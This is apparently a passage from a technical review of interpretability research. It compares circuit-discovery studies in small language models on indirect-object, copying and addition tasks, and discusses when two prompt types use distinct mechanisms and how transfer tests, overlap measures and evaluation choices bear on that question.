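For step 5, the method scales all the scores up from zero to their real values, with t running from 0 to 1, and adds up the candidate's influence along the way:

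attribution = ∫₀¹ Aₛ(t) × (cₛ − Σⱼ Aⱼ(t) cⱼ) dt

Here Aⱼ(t) is the attention weight on position j when the scores are at a fraction t of their real size. The bracket is what the candidate adds to the score of s minus what it adds to the average position's score. A candidate that raises every score equally gets zero, which is correct because it can't change the weights.

In an invented example, a head can attend to ten tokens, one of which is "Kelly". Signal A adds 3 to the score of "Kelly", signal B adds 3 to all ten scores, and signal C adds 2 to the score of "Kelly". With all three signals, the attention weight on "Kelly" is 0.94. Signal A has the largest attribution, and removing it lowers the weight to 0.45. Removing C as well lowers it to 0.10. If the method stops once the weight falls below 0.25, it returns A and C.

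The same procedure finds key-side signals, except that it removes a component's output along one direction from all the competing positions at once. A full trace starts from the components that contribute directly to the logit of the right answer. It explains where those heads attended, then does the same for the heads that supplied the signals, and continues until no attention is left to explain.

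In GPT-2 Small, the resulting circuits for the indirect-object task had 154 edges on average, compared with 639 for an earlier version of the method. Most signals used a single direction. A small circuit isn't necessarily correct, but interventions on these signals changed the model's performance more than interventions on random signals did. The method ranks the candidates only once, so the set it removes may not be the smallest possible. It also explains only why heads attend where they do, not how MLP layers compute their outputs.

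### Prompt families

Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 indirect-object prompts, 100 for each combination of fifteen wordings and two name orders. The prompts name either the recipient first ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to") or the giver first ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). The researchers traced a circuit for every prompt, measured the Jaccard similarity of every pair of circuits, and grouped the circuits by repeatedly merging the most similar groups.

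The groups, which Franco and colleagues call prompt families, differed between models. GPT-2 Small's circuits formed two clear clusters, one for each name order. Pythia-160M's circuits clustered mainly by wording. Gemma-2 2B's circuits tended slightly to separate by name order, but several clusters cut across both name order and wording. The families were easier to tell apart when the comparison included the direction each signal used, not only the heads and MLP layers.

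The split in GPT-2 is stronger evidence than the one in Pythia, because swapping two names keeps the prompt's words and length the same, while a new wording changes both. Length matters because the threshold in step 6 is 2.5 divided by the number of available positions, so a longer prompt has a lower threshold. Some of Pythia's families also differ very little. Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit for "working at the store" with one for "commuting to the station", and most of the signals matched almost one to one. One notable difference was that a head acted an extra time in the second circuit, perhaps because that prompt contains the word "to" twice and the model has to tell the two apart.

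### One head with two kinds of signal

In GPT-2, head 9.9 is a name mover in both families, but different signals direct its attention in each. On the giver-first prompt, four earlier heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attends from there to "Kelly" and copies the name.

This can't work on the recipient-first prompt, where "Justin" is the first of the two names. There, early heads mark "Justin" with signals whose labels describe more general structure, such as "structural or sequence-completing token". Head 8.6 writes a signal about tokens that repeat or mirror an earlier element. A signal for proper nouns helps in both families.

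The labels are only hypotheses. In a separate test on GPT-2 signals, a judge model used labels of this kind to distinguish the texts that best matched a signal from random texts. Its median accuracy was 70%, compared with 50% for guessing, and 63% of the signals passed a significance test. In Gemma-2 2B, only 31% passed. Franco and colleagues used a different language model to label the circuits above and did not test those labels this way.

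The difference between the two families doesn't depend on the labels. Between typical circuits of each family, the combined query-side signals reaching head 9.9 had a negative cosine similarity, and the key-side signals had a similarity near zero. But opposite signals could come from a single mechanism. One direction might stand for "second name" when positive and "first name" when negative. A circuit that always wrote the recipient's place in the order along that direction would then produce opposite signals for the two name orders, much as an induction head copies different words by the same rule. The near-zero key-side similarity and the different heads that mark the recipient count against this explanation but don't rule it out.

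Other parts of the two circuits are the same. Head 5.9 receives almost identical signals in both families. The query-side signals of head 3.2 in one family closely match those of head 4.7 in the other, so different heads can do similar work.

Franco and colleagues found a similar mixture across languages. They translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced 800 prompts in Gemma-2 2B and mGPT, a multilingual model. Mostly the same heads and MLP layers were active in all four languages, but the circuits clustered by language once the comparison included directions. Some of this clustering is unavoidable, because different words have different embeddings, which produce different signals. In Gemma, languages with more similar grammar or a closer common ancestry also had more similar circuits. That correlation rests on only six pairs of languages, and four other measures of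 linguistic distance showed no significant correlation.

### Phantom specialization

The 75 circuits in the copying experiment described earlier came from four bands of word frequency and a mixed condition, but Bayat Makou and colleagues used the same prompt structure throughout. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, so the model should predict the target.

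The circuits don't appear to be very specialised by word frequency. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, circuits for different frequency bands overlapped almost as much (0.366) as circuits within the same band (0.385), and far more than the 0.014 expected by chance for circuits of this size. Many edges did differ between bands, and circuits for rare words kept 3.2% of the model's edges, compared with 2.5% for very common words.

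Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure without a corresponding difference in function. One sign of it is that only 1% to 2% of the edges specific to a band appeared in all three searches for that band, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges shared by all five conditions. The shared edges also contain much of the textbook copying mechanism. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, all 25 heads that attended from the final position to the answer, as induction heads do, were in the shared part of the circuits.

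### Whether circuits transfer

Cross-condition transfer is a more direct test. It takes a circuit found on one kind of prompt and measures how well it works on another. Bayat Makou and colleagues began with the core shared by all conditions, added the edges they labelled as specific to one band, and measured the gain in accuracy:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other bands / gain on the circuit's own band

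The added edges raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band, depending on the model. This percentage would be close to zero if the edges helped only their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, while the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010.

The test may have added more than the edges unique to one band. In every model, the gain equals the whole gap between the shared core and the full circuit, yet Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges found in only one band add almost nothing. Both can be true if the test added every edge in a band's circuit outside the core, including those shared with some other bands. In that case, the result shows that whole circuits transfer well between bands, which still supports the main conclusion, but it is less informative about the edges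 unique to one band.

Averaging also hides that circuits transfer better in one direction than the other. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92.1% on more common words, while circuits for more common words scored only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words are larger and tend to contain the edges of the smaller ones. A smaller circuit could fail on rarer words because it lacks some useful edges, even if both circuits use the same mechanism.

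A small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 for a circuit's own band remained in all five models. It was not significant when the researchers replaced the removed activations with averages, and it almost disappeared when they replaced them with zeros. But in the larger models, zeros also damaged the circuits so badly that little accuracy was left to compare.

A different change to the task removed the ten words in the middle. In Pythia-160M, the circuits for the short and long versions had a similarity of 0.539, but transfer efficiency was 96.7%.

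### Swapping internal states

Transfer tests compare circuits found by a search, whereas interchange interventions work on the full model and need no search. Bayat Makou and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position of a prompt with, for example, rare words into a run on a prompt with common words. They then checked whether the model predicted the first prompt's target word. In the four larger models, at the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of word-frequency bands. The success rates for copying between bands and within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

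This shows that the model stores the answer in a compatible form in all bands. It is weaker evidence that the model found the answer in the same way, because copying the residual stream worked best at a late layer, such as layer 21 of 24 in the largest model. By then, the last position may already hold the word the model is about to predict, and two different mechanisms could produce that word in the same form. Copying the residual stream at layers 0 to 2 never transferred the answer.

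Word frequency does affect some of the processing. When the researchers converted the residual stream at each layer into a prediction, the prediction settled on the final answer 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. They did not find the cause. The same circuit could still process both kinds of word, taking more layers to reach a clear answer for rare ones.

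### Controls and a second task

In the positive control described earlier, transfer efficiency between the copying rule and the memorised rule was −6%, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. Circuits from separate searches for the same rule transferred almost perfectly. The control did not include interchange interventions, so it does not show whether those would have detected the difference.

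The second task was subject-verb agreement, using prompts with another noun between the subject and "is" or "are". Transfer efficiency was 94% to 99% across the three bands that could be matched for word length. The only significant advantage for a circuit's own band was the small one in Pythia-410M mentioned earlier. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger in this task, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common words to rare ones than the reverse. This is consistent with circuit size causing the one-way pattern in the copying task.

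### Keeping whole components or single edges

The result of a transfer test depends on what the researchers leave intact. In edge-level evaluation, they keep only the edges in the circuit and replace what every other edge carries with activations from an altered prompt. In source-level evaluation, they keep every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation or something similar.

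Suppose components A and B can each send output to C and D. One circuit consists of the edges A→C and B→D, and another of A→D and B→C. They share no edges, so their Jaccard similarity is zero. But source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if any of them is in the circuit, so it keeps all four edges for both circuits. The two circuits therefore get the same score on every prompt, and a transfer test between them can't fail.

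Source-level evaluation can also make an incomplete circuit look nearly complete. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the core shared by all conditions at both the source level and the edge level. Source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model. In the largest, it was 85 points higher because source-level evaluation restored many edges that the search had discarded.

Comparing whole components causes a related problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), the component-level circuits of any two tasks in the Gemma-2 models had a similarity of at least 0.62 under one common method. The circuits for Boolean logic and indirect objects were identical. It is implausible that the model solves those two tasks in the same way, so a similar overlap between two kinds of prompt is not good evidence of a shared mechanism.

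Overlap is more informative if the shared components also do the same thing. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task, such as giving antonyms, with prompts that only show examples of it. On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73% of the attention heads that the paper calls lexical task heads. The shared heads also produced the same outputs for both kinds of prompt, although heads reused by different tasks often produce different outputs.

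### Why the two findings are compatible

| | Franco and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What changed in the prompts | Name order, wording and language | How common the words are |
| Prompts used to find one circuit | 1 | 1,050 |
| What they compared most closely | Signals that direct attention | Edges and accuracy |
| Transfer tests between conditions | No | Yes |

Bayat Makou and colleagues found that different edges can carry out the same computation, and Franco and colleagues found that the same head can receive different signals. These findings are compatible unless edges and signals always change together. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite head 9.9 as the reverse of their finding.

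A transfer test on edges could easily miss what Franco and colleagues observed, because it keeps a connection open without fixing what passes through it. If a circuit from giver-first prompts includes the edge from head 8.6 to head 9.9, that edge will carry the recipient-first signal when the prompt names the recipient first. The circuit could then score well on both kinds of prompt even if the signals belong to two different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues also made a single decision about whether to keep each edge for the whole prompt, so two bands could use the same edge at different positions without reducing transfer. They acknowledge that they did not test for specialisation between positions or between features inside a component.

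Some of the differences between prompt families could also be spurious. Franco and colleagues trace each prompt directly, so their circuits don't vary with the sample of prompts as averaged circuits do. But if heads 3.2 and 4.7 write nearly the same signal, it may not matter which one appears in a prompt's circuit. Clustering still counts the swap as a difference, and without transfer tests we can't tell how many of the differences between families are of this kind.

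### Transfer between versions of one task

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits transfer between prompts with different structures. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter while keeping the rule that determines the answer. In GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they identified a circuit separately for each version on which the model was accurate enough, then tested pairs of circuits on each other's prompts.

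| Task | Both directions transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

On the repeated-sequence task, which is the closest to the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues, every pair of circuits transferred in both directions. On the indirect-object task, all three models had at least one pair that transferred in neither direction. So the number of circuits may depend on the task, and the two studies may have reached different conclusions partly because they chose different tasks.

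A failure to transfer in one direction is hard to interpret because, as Rai and colleagues note, one mechanism may contain the other, or the two may partly overlap. Some failures were also gradual. In the box task, they varied which of eight objects the question concerned. In Qwen, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than having no circuit. Faithfulness fell steadily from the first object to the eighth, so there was no obvious boundary between two mechanisms.

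Rai and colleagues counted a failure only if the loss of faithfulness was larger than the variation from resampling the test prompts. This threshold doesn't account for variation from the circuit search itself. A second circuit for the same version, found on new prompts, might also have lost some faithfulness, so small failures could be due to the search. A drop from 0.93 to 0.27 is much harder to explain this way.

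Edge overlap again predicted transfer poorly. The median similarity was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither.

The study also shows how averaging over prompts can hide two mechanisms. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the box task, and the box circuit had 0.12 on addition. Rai and colleagues then searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of both tasks. This circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the separate circuits. About 15% of its edges were found only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 28% in both. A circuit that works on every prompt in a dataset may therefore be two circuits combined. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their individual edge scores before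 averaging, and treating the groups as hypotheses to test.

### The same repetition from different prompts

Two mechanisms can also produce the same words. Language models often fall into loops, repeating one phrase indefinitely. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) compared two ways of causing these loops. They gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of ordinary sentences and always chose the most likely next token, which led to loops 82% of the time. For each loop, they made a second prompt by writing the looping phrase twice. Both prompts led to the same repeated text.

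When an ordinary sentence led to the loop, the 1.4-billion-parameter model's confidence in the next token was high from the beginning. With the second kind of prompt, its confidence started much lower and rose quickly over the first few repetitions. Mahaut and Franzon also found that sampling from several likely tokens, instead of always taking the top one, affected the two conditions differently.

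To find which heads contributed to the loop, Mahaut and Franzon trained a linear map from each head's output to a prediction and measured how strongly that prediction favoured continuing the loop. Heads 4.4 and 9.9 (of this model, not GPT-2) favoured continuing it both after ordinary sentences and after the written-out repetitions. Head 8.12 did so only after ordinary sentences, and head 10.2 mainly after the written-out repetitions. After ordinary sentences, the two shared heads became fully active only once the text contained two copies of the phrase. They suggest that one mechanism starts the loop and that the loop's repetitions then activate ordinary copying from context.

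Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this as genuine specialisation. By their own standard the evidence is incomplete, because the measure records what a head's output favours, not what would happen without that head. The difference in confidence shows only that the prompts affect the model differently, which could happen even with a single mechanism. The changing set of heads is more suggestive, and it means a model could switch mechanisms partway through a text while its output stays the same.

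### Circuit stability and generalisation

If a model uses a different circuit for each version of a task, it may also fail on new versions. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, tested this idea without deciding which edges belong to a circuit. In a "soft circuit", every edge e keeps a score:

c(e) = average loss with e ablated − average loss with nothing ablated

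The similarity of two soft circuits is the rank correlation between their scores. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the soft circuits for randomly chosen pairs of subtasks have a high correlation on average, for every way of dividing up the task that the researcher considers.

Sun studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, dividing it into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. Sun linked subtasks whose circuits had a correlation of at least 0.6, which gave about five families. Problems with a longer first number fell into a different family from problems with a longer second number, although the order makes no difference to the sum. The order also affected the model's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points.

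Sun takes this as a sign that the model doesn't apply one general method of addition. However, the number of families depends partly on the chosen cutoff. At a cutoff of 0.4 there was only one family, which suggests that all the subtasks rely on some of the same components. As the cutoff approached 1, every subtask became its own family.

Differences in accuracy could also cause the differences between circuits. An edge's score is a change in loss, so it depends on how well the model already does. If the model gets most answers wrong on some subtask, ablating a useful edge may do little further damage, and the ranking of edges will change even if the model attempts the same method. A transfer test could distinguish the two explanations. If the model has two methods, a circuit found on problems with a longer first number should fail on problems with a longer second number, even those the model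 answers correctly. The circuit should work on those correctly answered problems if the model uses one method that fails more often in one order.

### What would show that two circuits differ

To show convincingly that a model uses two mechanisms for a task, researchers first need a baseline from repeating the circuit search on fresh prompts of the same kind. Those circuits should work on each other's prompts, while circuits found on different kinds of prompts should each fail on the other kind. The circuits should be similar in size, and each should be tested with only its own edges kept. Failure in both directions matters because a smaller circuit can fail just by lacking a few edges of a larger one.

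Removing the parts specific to one condition should then damage only that condition, as in the control with copying and memorised answers. If neither removal causes damage, the parts may be irrelevant, or self-repair may have hidden their effect.

Even circuits that transfer perfectly may carry different signals, so testing for the kind of difference that Franco and colleagues describe requires intervening on the signals themselves. In GPT-2, a researcher could remove the "second item" signal from the recipient's position. If there are two mechanisms, this should hurt performance on giver-first prompts and barely affect it on recipient-first prompts, and removing the more general structural signals should do the opposite.

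A researcher could also copy the query-side signals that head 9.9 receives on a recipient-first prompt into a giver-first prompt. If the model represents the two name orders as two values of one variable, the head should attend to the first name instead of the second. If the model uses a separate mechanism for each order, neither name would carry a mark that matches the copied signals, and the head's attention should spread out or move to an attention sink.
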